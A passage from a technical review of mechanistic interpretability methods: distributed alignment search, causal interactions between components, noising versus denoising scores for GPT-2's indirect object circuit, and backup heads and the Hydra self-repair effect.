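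DAS learns the rotation from data. For two variables, it replaces a layer's activations on the base, h(b), with

$$h^{*}=R^{-1}\big(P_0R\,h(b)+P_1R\,h(s_1)+P_2R\,h(s_2)\big).$$

R rotates the activations. P₁ and P₂ keep the coordinates assigned to the two variables, and P₀ keeps the rest. The network then continues from h\*. With the network fixed, an optimiser adjusts R to make the outputs match the high-level model's predictions as often as possible. The earlier warning that a flexible map may do some of the computing itself applies to DAS.

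### One relation or both

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality, using random vectors in place of shapes, until the networks answered every test question correctly. They then ran DAS with two high-level models, one with a variable only for whether the left pair matches and one with a variable for each pair. The table shows IIA at the first hidden layer. The last column follows from the number of coordinates that DAS assigns to each variable.

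| Neurons in layer | Coordinates per variable | Left relation only | Both relations | Coordinates a joint swap replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 85% | 88% | 2 of 16 |
| 16 | 2 | 85% | 97% | 4 of 16 |
| 16 | 8 | 90% | 100% | 16 of 16 |
| 32 | 2 | 92% | 93% | 4 of 32 |
| 32 | 4 | 94% | 97% | 8 of 32 |
| 32 | 16 | 99% | 99% | 32 of 32 |

These are the best of three runs, scored on the data used to train the rotation. A search over blocks of neurons without rotation reached only 60% for both relations and 64% for the left relation. At the second layer, DAS reached at most 67% for both relations.

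The scores for both relations include joint swaps from two sources and swaps of one relation from a single source, so a score can be high even when some joint swaps fail.

The 100% result is in one way stronger than it looks, because the two variables fill the whole layer. A joint swap therefore replaces everything from the base in that layer and produces exactly the same activations as patching the left relation from one source into a run on the other. Single swaps with enough different bases would already cover the combinations, and the network does combine the two relations as the algorithm predicts. The 90% for the left relation in the same row is probably due to a poor search, since the rotation that scored 100% for both would also have worked for the left relation alone.

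A second experiment used BERT and a simpler inference task, MoNLI. The premise and hypothesis differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a negation reverses the answer. The high-level model has one variable for negation and one for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word, so its output contains an equality-type interaction. DAS searched only the vector of the token BERT uses for its final classification.

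At the ninth layer, DAS reached 100% both for word entailment alone and for the two variables together. The joint test checked more, since the two variables took up 512 of the vector's 768 coordinates and the other tokens still came from the base. At the seventh layer, word entailment alone scored 88–91%, but the two variables together scored only 65–67%. Testing only word entailment would have made the seventh layer look like a fairly good match. Geiger and colleagues do not give a score for negation alone, so the drop could mean that negation is not yet represented at that layer or that the two variables combine wrongly.

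They also used a second rotation to check what the variables contain. It could split BERT's word entailment variable into the identities of the two words with an IIA of 97–98%. The activations held the words themselves, and the network had apparently not yet computed the relation between them, although the single high-level variable already included it. In the equality network, by contrast, the attempt to find the first object's identity inside the left relation scored about 50%, no better than chance.

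### Explanations that hold for some inputs

A part of the network may do one job on some inputs and a different job on others. If so, a single small algorithm fits the network only partly, however carefully the researcher chooses locations.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) respond by combining several simple high-level models in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Each input puts the network in one of several computational states, and each state has its own simple model. A network that adds x, y and z might add x and y first on some inputs and y and z first on others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on two toy tasks and found that the combined models described it more accurately than the simple models did alone.

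They found a trade-off between a hypothesis's faithfulness, which they measure by IIA, and its strength, which they define as the number of inputs it explains. Their method lets a researcher choose a level of faithfulness and then finds the best combination at that level, which at least makes the trade-off visible. An IIA of 99% on a tenth of the inputs is often easier to get than an IIA of 80% on all of them.

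Splitting the inputs is justified only if the network does something different in each group. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* why it is risky to infer this from the circuits that an automatic search finds. They used a copying task in which a model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and must then produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data.

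Three extractions for each combination of model and frequency condition produced 75 circuits, using five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control). The search removes a connection whenever removing it changes the output by less than a set threshold. In the largest model, it kept about 2.6% of 80,581 connections.

Connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits looked specialised because they differed between bands and were larger for rare words, but repeated extractions within one band also gave different circuits.

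Redundancy can explain this. If connections A and B form an OR arrangement, either one is enough. A search that tests A first removes it and then has to keep B, while a search that tests B first keeps A. The resulting circuits share no connections, although the network works the same way in both cases. Neither circuit shows that A and B can replace each other, so an apparent difference between inputs may reflect a missing interaction.

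The way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. If they keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected, accuracy can rise by up to 85 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, so the word-frequency result is not just a failure to notice specialisation. They might still have missed very small effects, and they did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component. Other changes to the input may matter more than word frequency. They cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that circuits for individual prompts fell into families according to the prompt's template.

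### Sorting inputs by how they respond to swaps

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, group inputs by their behaviour under intervention. They return to the 2021 study's graph, which links two inputs when swaps between them succeed in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

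Their clearest example is a version of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned to compute (A AND B) OR C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that one location at the seventh layer holds the final answer, and used DAS to measure its IIA, which was about 78%.

This location turned out to track only C. To work out what such a location should score, we write D for A AND B, which is true a quarter of the time. Patching the location gives the base's D OR the source's C, while the hypothesis predicts the source's D OR the source's C.

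| D in the base and source | Share of pairs | Swaps that match the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56.25% | 100% |
| True in both | 6.25% | 100% |
| Different | 37.5% | 50% |

The total is 81%, close to the measured value. As expected, the method sorted the inputs into a group where D is false and a group where D is true, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them.

The wrong hypothesis appears correct within either group. When D is false, the answer is C. When D is true, the answer is always "true" and patching C never changes it, so the hypothesis passes even though the location has no effect on the answer. C and D have an interaction of −1, as in any OR, but measuring it requires both values of D, and each group contains only one. A researcher who kept only the larger group and reported its IIA would have removed the cases needed to reveal the interaction.

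Li and colleagues instead compared the groups and saw that D separated them. They added D to the high-level model and found a location where it had a near-perfect IIA. When they repeated the procedure on an earlier, weaker location for D, the groups differed in A, so they split D into A and B. This recovered the whole formula from a hypothesis that had only the output. The result also counts against the formula (A OR C) AND (B OR C), which gives the same answers but has no step that computes A AND B.

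The results on larger models are less complete. The task gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out new inputs on which the IIA was 98%.

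That group contains several positions, so many of the swaps in it should change the answer, which makes passing them informative. But the sorting doesn't explain how the model finds statements in the middle of the list, or what reduces the effect of position there. Finding out what position interacts with requires looking at the inputs that failed.

In the third experiment, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model, for a location that represents the language spoken in a city. The IIA on new data was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But if every city in a group has the same language, the hypothesis predicts that no swap will change the answer, so a location with no effect would score perfectly. The 2021 requirement that at least one swap change the label was meant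 to exclude such groups. Li and colleagues conclude that the location separates a few major languages and does not represent language in general.

Whether sorting reveals a missing interaction therefore depends on what the researcher does with the inputs outside the good group. In the logic task, the difference between the groups became a variable with its own location, so the researcher can test it by taking C from one source and D from another, drawing the sources from both groups, and checking all four combinations against the OR equation. Li and colleagues list as a limitation that their experiments mostly concern one variable at a time, and they expect interacting variables to make large groups with high IIA harder to find.

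## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2: interactions hidden in single-head scores

Researchers often look for a circuit by disabling a network's components one at a time and keeping those with the largest effects. If components interact, the effect of disabling one alone can be a badly misleading measure of its importance. The best-documented case is a circuit in GPT-2 small that predicts the name that finishes a sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified it in *Interpretability in the Wild*, partly by disabling whole groups of attention heads. Later researchers could therefore compare single-head scores with the group results.

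### The task and the circuit

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the sentence and John is the subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates. They mainly measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

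The circuit finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and copy its position |
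| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Supply similar information, using the previous token heads' marks |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
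| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Help to produce the name when the name movers are disabled |

To run the circuit by itself, Wang and colleagues replaced each activation outside it with its average over sentences that had three different names, so that no name was repeated. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Treating the circuit as a high-level model means marginalising the other 118 heads. The strict definitions would then require that no setting of those heads could change the answer, but the 87% was measured at only one joint setting, with all of them fixed at their averages.

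Wang and colleagues also left the feed-forward layers running as normal. Disabling any one of them after the first did little harm, but disabling all of those layers at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1. These layers therefore interact strongly, but the circuit diagram omits them.

Some parts of the circuit do combine almost additively. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about the repeated name, one for which name it is and one for where it first appeared. With both signals intact, the logit difference was 3.55. Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77, reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16. The interaction is −3.16 − 1.77 + 0.99 + 3.55 = −0.39, which is small compared with the separate effects of −1.78 and −4.54.

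### How the backup heads came to light

Each kind of head in the circuit has several copies. To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues disabled the three they knew about at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors, and the negative name mover L10H7 had begun to help.

They then picked the eight heads outside the other groups that now had the largest direct effects on the output, which exclude anything a head does through later heads. Four of the eight, L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10, behave much like name movers. The other four vary. L11H2, for example, mostly copies the wrong name. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

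A circuit can match the full model without including any backup heads, so "Interpretability in the Wild" also tests for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behave alike. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. But the smaller circuit failed the completeness test when it involved removing whole groups of heads, because the full model had backup heads and the smaller circuit did not.

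The 26-head circuit passed that test and another on random sets of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. So the circuit poorly predicts the effects of some joint interventions, even though it passed group tests.

### Corrupting a head or restoring it

Most circuit studies since then have scored components one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two ways to do this with activation patching. Both use a clean prompt, a, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, a′. For this task, a′ can be the same sentence with three unrelated names.

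Noising runs the model on the clean prompt, but gives one component its activation from the corrupted prompt, and measures how much performance the model loses. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but gives one component its clean activation, and measures how much performance returns. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two are not symmetric, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive exactly how they differ.

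Take a head M. The residual stream just after M is the sum of M's output, h, and everything that bypasses M, r. The bypass consists of the stream as it entered the layer and the outputs of the layer's other heads. The logit difference is then some function Φ(r, h). Write r and h for the values on the clean prompt, and r′ and h′ for those on the corrupted one. There are four possible runs:

| Run | Bypass | Head | Logit difference |
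|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | r | h | Y(a) |
| Noised | r | h′ | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| Denoised | r′ | h | Y(a′, M(a)) |
| Corrupted | r′ | h′ | Y(a′) |

The noising effect is the difference between the first two rows, and the denoising effect is the difference between the last two:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a')),\qquad \mathrm{PIE}=Y(a',M(a))-Y(a').$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{INT}=Y(a)-Y(a,M(a'))-Y(a',M(a))+Y(a').$$

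This is the interaction formula from the start, with the head as one part and its whole bypass as the other. It follows that

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\mathrm{PIE}+\mathrm{INT}.$$

A noising score therefore combines the head's own effect with the change in that effect when everything around the head is clean. A head with a low score may have little effect, or it may have a large effect that the interaction cancels. The full difference between the clean and corrupted runs is PIE + PDE + INT, where PDE is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), the effect of the bypass while the head stays corrupted.

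Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE). However, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that they call PIE.

In one of Pearl's examples, a patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing, and count recovery as 1. Giving the patient aspirin without the drug brings no recovery, so the indirect effect through aspirin is 0 by Pearl's definition. Giving the drug but withholding the aspirin prevents recovery, so the indirect effect is 1 by the definition of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. The total effect is also 1, and all of it comes from the interaction between the drug and aspirin.

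Epidemiologists studied INT before interpretability researchers did, under the name "mediated interaction". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula for it. Mediated interaction is one of the four parts into which the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele divides a total effect.

### When the interaction vanishes

The upper limit on interactions described at the start follows from the four runs above. Let δ_M = h − h′ and δ_B = r − r′ be the changes in the head's output and in its bypass, and let Ψ(z) be the logit difference as a function of the residual stream z. The four runs put z at the corners of a parallelogram, P, with sides δ_M and δ_B. NIE and PIE are the changes in Ψ along the two sides parallel to δ_M. They differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_M changes between these two sides.

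To measure that change, Vaidyanathan and colleagues define g(s, t) = Ψ(z′ + sδ_M + tδ_B), where z′ is the corrupted corner and s and t run from 0 to 1. Writing each side as an integral of its slope, and then the difference in slope as a second integral, gives

$$\mathrm{INT}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt=\delta_M^{\top}\bar H\,\delta_B .$$

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over P. This leads to the bound

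$$|\mathrm{INT}|\le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z\in P}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert .$$

For a product of two numbers, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, so changes of 6 and 3 give an interaction of 18, as in the product row of the table at the start. The bound can be much larger than the interaction. For example, the function m² + b² is curved, but changing m has the same effect whatever b is, so the interaction is zero.

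INT is zero under the conditions given at the start, and also whenever the effects of moving the head and moving the bypass add within P. These conditions all apply even to networks with kinks, such as ReLU networks. But the bound requires a smooth function, which GPT-2 computes.

Real models often fail to meet these conditions. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by NIE and by PIE, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.10 to 0.996 across combinations of task and model. Whether a researcher corrupts components or restores them makes almost no difference at 0.996, but at 0.10 the two methods produce nearly unrelated rankings. The compiled programs mentioned at the start would rarely show this disagreement, because most of them contain almost no interaction.

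### Scores for the 26 heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts by patching in activations from each pair's corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues used average activations, which don't correspond to any actual input, so PIE and INT are undefined for them. The table shows a selection of heads, ranked from most helpful (1) to most harmful (144).

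| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
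| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly all of its effect. L9H6 has the second-highest PIE, but corrupting it in a clean run improves the model's answer, so it ranks among the three most harmful heads by NIE.

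This is partly because later heads react when a name mover stops working. L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 when the three name movers are intact, but raises it by 0.27 once they are gone. The high PIE has a different cause. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component's clean activation already reflects the clean state of everything before it, so restoring L9H9 also restores what earlier heads computed to select "Mary".

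The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the opposite pattern. Their PIE is close to zero, and almost all of their NIE is interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name for this part of the circuit to detect. It also usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Restoring a head that steers attention away from "John" has little effect when there is no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

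Each ranking therefore misses different heads. By the published ranks, the top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are on that list, but L9H6 and several backups are not. The top 26 by PIE include 14 of the circuit's heads. All three name movers and most of the backups are there, but only one of those nine early heads, L5H5. Together, the two lists cover 23 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other three, L10H7, L11H10 and L11H2, have negative scores on both measures, so a researcher would also have to look at the bottom of the rankings to find them.

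These scores are also averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the absolute value of its mean. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are still precise (the 95% interval for L9H9's PIE is ±0.073), but they may be a poor guide to a head's effect on a single sentence.

### Removing groups of heads

INT describes how one head interacts with everything around it. To see what happens when several components fail together, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a theorem about noising any set of components, C. Let Y(C) be the logit difference when the model runs on the clean prompt with every component in C corrupted, and let Y(∅) be the ordinary clean result. Then

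$$Y(\emptyset)-Y(C)=\sum_{M\in C}\mathrm{NIE}(M)+\sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\mathrm{xINT}(T),$$

where the cross-interaction of a set T is

$$\mathrm{xINT}(T)=-\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R).$$

The total loss is thus the sum of the single-component losses plus a correction for every pair, every triple and so on. Replacing each NIE with PIE + INT splits the loss further. In the majority-vote network, no unit has an effect alone, so the corrections make up the whole loss. For 26 heads, there are more than 67 million corrections.

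For a pair, the definition reduces to

$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B)=Y(A)+Y(B)-Y(\{A,B\})-Y(\emptyset).$$

Because xINT describes a loss, its sign is the opposite of the sign in the interaction formula at the start. xINT is positive when either of two components is enough on its own, since the loss when both fail is greater than the sum of the losses when each fails alone. It is negative when one component depends on the other's output, because once one has failed, the other's failure adds less to the loss.

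The theorem also applies if we treat the circuit as one component and the remaining 118 heads as another. The measured effects were as follows.

| Heads corrupted | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

The separate losses add up to 6.19, but corrupting every head causes a loss of only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report a cross-interaction of −2.52, which matches the difference apart from rounding. Corrupting every head did less damage than corrupting the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so the interaction is not an artefact of averaging.

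The effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. Corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they were helping. When the circuit is already corrupted, corrupting them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. If the intact model's logit difference is near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, it falls to roughly −1.2 when only the circuit is corrupted and to close to zero when all heads are corrupted.

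One plausible reason is that some of the 118 heads also copy names from the sentence. When intact, the S-inhibition heads may direct this copying towards "Mary". Without them, "John" has an advantage because it appears twice. When every head is corrupted, nothing carries either name from the clean sentence to the output, and the preference for "John" disappears.

The summary that leaves out these 118 heads therefore cannot represent a group of heads whose contribution changes sign. The circuit also looks less complete under this test than in the original study. Corrupting the heads outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44, or 39% of the effect of corrupting all heads, while the original gap was 13% of the full model's logit difference. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the original study patched in averages and its circuit specified token positions as well as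 heads.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already found a similar effect when they removed connections instead of heads. When they patched in activations from an altered prompt, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out just the circuit, both for the IOI circuit and for a circuit that compares years. This did not happen when they set activations to zero. They concluded that a circuit's quality can't be judged only by the damage from removing it, because that measure is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset.

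The theorem offers a fuller explanation. An interaction always depends on the two states that the researcher compares, and setting activations to zero produces a different state from using the activations on another prompt. We would therefore expect the sensitivity that Shi and colleagues saw if the circuit and the rest of the model interact. For the same reason, −2.52 is not a fixed property of GPT-2 and would change with a different kind of corrupted prompt.

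Shi and colleagues also tested six published circuits against three strict criteria. A circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should leave no trace of the ability, and it should have no unnecessary connections. Two compiled circuits met all three criteria and the IOI circuit met none. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections with little effect. As they removed more, the circuit sometimes matched the model less closely and then more closely again, which they attribute to mechanisms such as the negative heads.

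### Which heads interact with which

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured cross-interactions between particular heads and groups. In the table, a head's NIE with the partner corrupted is its ordinary NIE plus the cross-interaction.

| Head | Partner | NIE, partner intact | NIE, partner corrupted | xINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L5H5 (induction) | L8H6 (S-inhibition) | 1.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| L10H7 (negative) | L8H6 (S-inhibition) | −1.25 | −0.62 | +0.63 |
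| L10H7 (negative) | Three name movers | −1.25 | 0.27 | +1.52 |
| L10H2 (backup) | Three name movers | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| L11H2 (backup) | Three name movers | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H10 (backup) | Three name movers | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The first row is part of a consistent pattern. The four S-inhibition heads and the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads form 36 pairs, all with a negative cross-interaction. This fits the circuit diagram, in which the early heads detect the repetition and the S-inhibition heads pass it on, so each matters less once the other has failed. Heimersheim and Nanda would call this an AND structure.

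The negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads seem to direct their attention to "Mary", just as they do for the ordinary name movers. Corrupting L8H6 therefore halves the harm the negative name movers do. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction, although these heads are not backups for each other. Pairs of backup heads also have positive cross-interactions, so a researcher can't identify the relationship between two heads from a positive cross-interaction alone.

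The results for the backup heads are the most surprising. If a head stands in for the name movers, its NIE should rise when they fail. But for three of the four backup heads that resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the cross-interaction with the name movers is at most 0.02 in magnitude. The NIE of the fourth, L10H6, rises by only 0.10. The largest changes are in L10H2, which attends to both names equally, and L11H2, which normally favours the wrong name.

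This result is consistent with the original experiment, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers by replacing their activations with averages, then chose heads whose direct effect was large. A head can pass that test even if its effect did not grow. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the change in each head's full effect, including its effect through later heads. Their result still suggests that "backup" is the wrong word for some of the heads given that label. L10H10, for example, would probably not make up for the loss of the name movers.

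The same kind of redundancy appears in a circuit where nobody had looked for it. Michael Hanna and colleagues had described how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They presented the early feed-forward layers mostly as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that layer 2 has positive cross-interactions with layers 1 and 3, so their functions partly overlap. In a pure chain, every pair would have a negative cross-interaction. Disabling layer 1 alone lowers the score by 0.374 and disabling layer 2 alone lowers it by 0.517, but disabling both lowers it by 1.107. The sum of the separate losses is therefore 0.216 less than the joint loss, a shortfall of about a fifth.

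### Interaction as a diagnostic

Researchers can remove INT, which complicates the scores, by using PIE instead of NIE, but this drops most of the early heads from the IOI circuit. They could also choose a corrupted prompt closer to the clean one, so that the activations differ less.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tried this with symmetric token replacement, which swaps key words for similar ones. INT nearly vanished and the two rankings almost agreed. But all four induction heads fell out of the NIE top 26, including L5H5, which had ranked second with three unrelated names. Heimersheim and Nanda give a general reason to expect this, which is that patching reveals only components that respond to what differs between the prompts. Some alterations they list for this task still leave a repeated name in the sentence.

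Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report INT and use it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, who argue that medical researchers often treat this quantity as a nuisance when it carries useful clinical information. In the IOI circuit, three combinations of scores correspond to recognisable roles:

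- A negative INT with a larger PIE than NIE suggests that the rest of the model compensates for the head, as with the name movers.
- A positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that the head works only in the right context, as with the induction heads.
- A positive INT with a negative PIE suggests a harmful head that the rest of the model partly counteracts, as with the negative name movers.

There is a strong case for measuring INT, partly because doing so takes little compute. Scoring every head by denoising as well as noising roughly doubles the number of runs, whereas testing every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint interventions for each prompt pair, even without testing triples.

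INT is unreliable for finding specific interactions, though. L11H2 has an INT of only 0.002, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on anything else, yet it switches from harmful to helpful when the name movers fail. L10H10 has an INT of −0.368, which looks like compensation by or for the name movers, but it has almost no interaction with them. INT compares a head with its entire bypass, where interactions of opposite sign can cancel. A large INT is a good reason to run joint tests, but a small INT doesn't rule out interactions that those tests could find.

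### How far the results generalise

Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that their reading of INT worked for this circuit because of three conditions. First, the corrupted prompts were designed to isolate the detection of repeated names. Second, the circuit has distinct groups of heads with different functions, and INT was fairly consistent within most of them. When a function is spread over many components, the interactions are mixtures that may have no clear meaning. Third, Wang and colleagues had already worked out the groups, so the scores could be compared with them. In a new model, a researcher who sees a negative INT can't look up whether the head is a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that researchers who measure INT still need to search over combinations, but hope that it can narrow the search.

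Even for this task, the circuit's behaviour depends on the prompts. Wang and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to design prompts that should cause errors, by adding a sentence that also repeated the right name. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

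*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit does significantly better than the full model on variants of the task in which the right name is repeated too. In the full model, L8H6 divides its attention between the second mentions of the two names. Isolating the circuit replaces the information that L8H6 receives from every position except the second mention of the wrong name, so L8H6 concentrates on that mention and suppresses the wrong name. The test that isolates the circuit therefore removes an interaction present in the full model, where the two names compete for L8H6's attention.

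## Methods that score sets of components

Wang and colleagues found GPT-2's backup heads by disabling a group of heads they already knew did the same job. Researchers studying a new model don't know which heads do the same job, and they can't test every set of heads. Several recent methods are designed to estimate the interactions between components from a limited number of runs.

### Two throwers and one bottle

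Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Removing either throw alone would not save the bottle, so testing one throw at a time suggests that neither child broke it. Philosophers call this case preemption. If both rocks hit at the same instant, they call it overdetermination.

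If we count a broken bottle as 1, preemption and overdetermination give the same four results, 0 if nobody throws and 1 otherwise. This is the OR pattern, with an interaction of −1. The interaction formula shows that either throw is enough, but it doesn't distinguish the two cases, because they differ only in an intermediate variable, whether Billy's rock hits the bottle.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability has this problem too, because most of its causal methods change one component at a time and measure the effect. If two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, removing either one alone does little, and a search may discard both. Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, single ablations find the primary cause and miss the backup. That is true when the backup compensates only partly, but if it compensates fully, as in the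 story, single ablations miss both.

Mueller points out that even if a fast search misses only a few components, the omissions could systematically hide some kinds of information, because networks may store those kinds more redundantly than others. Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that share an effect usually add to it, so each can still be detected.

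A search that keeps only components with an effect on the final output can also miss steps in a causal chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In Pythia 70M, earlier researchers had found a feature that helps to continue numbered lists, but their circuit showed nothing feeding into it. When Mueller searched for what affects that feature, the new circuit included features for particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

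### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair at the level of whole layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

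Later layers were compensating for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred token, also lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations at the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

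The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of such redundancy. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout of causing it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

They also give a toy model in which a component's total effect can be zero for two different reasons. The component passes on a value u, and a later component adds something to it. In cancellation, the later component always subtracts whatever it receives, so the output is 0. In repair, the later component supplies u only when the first is ablated, so the output stays at u. Ablating the first component alone changes the output in neither case. Ablating both leaves the output at 0 under cancellation but lowers it from u to 0 under repair, so a joint test can distinguish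 the two.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

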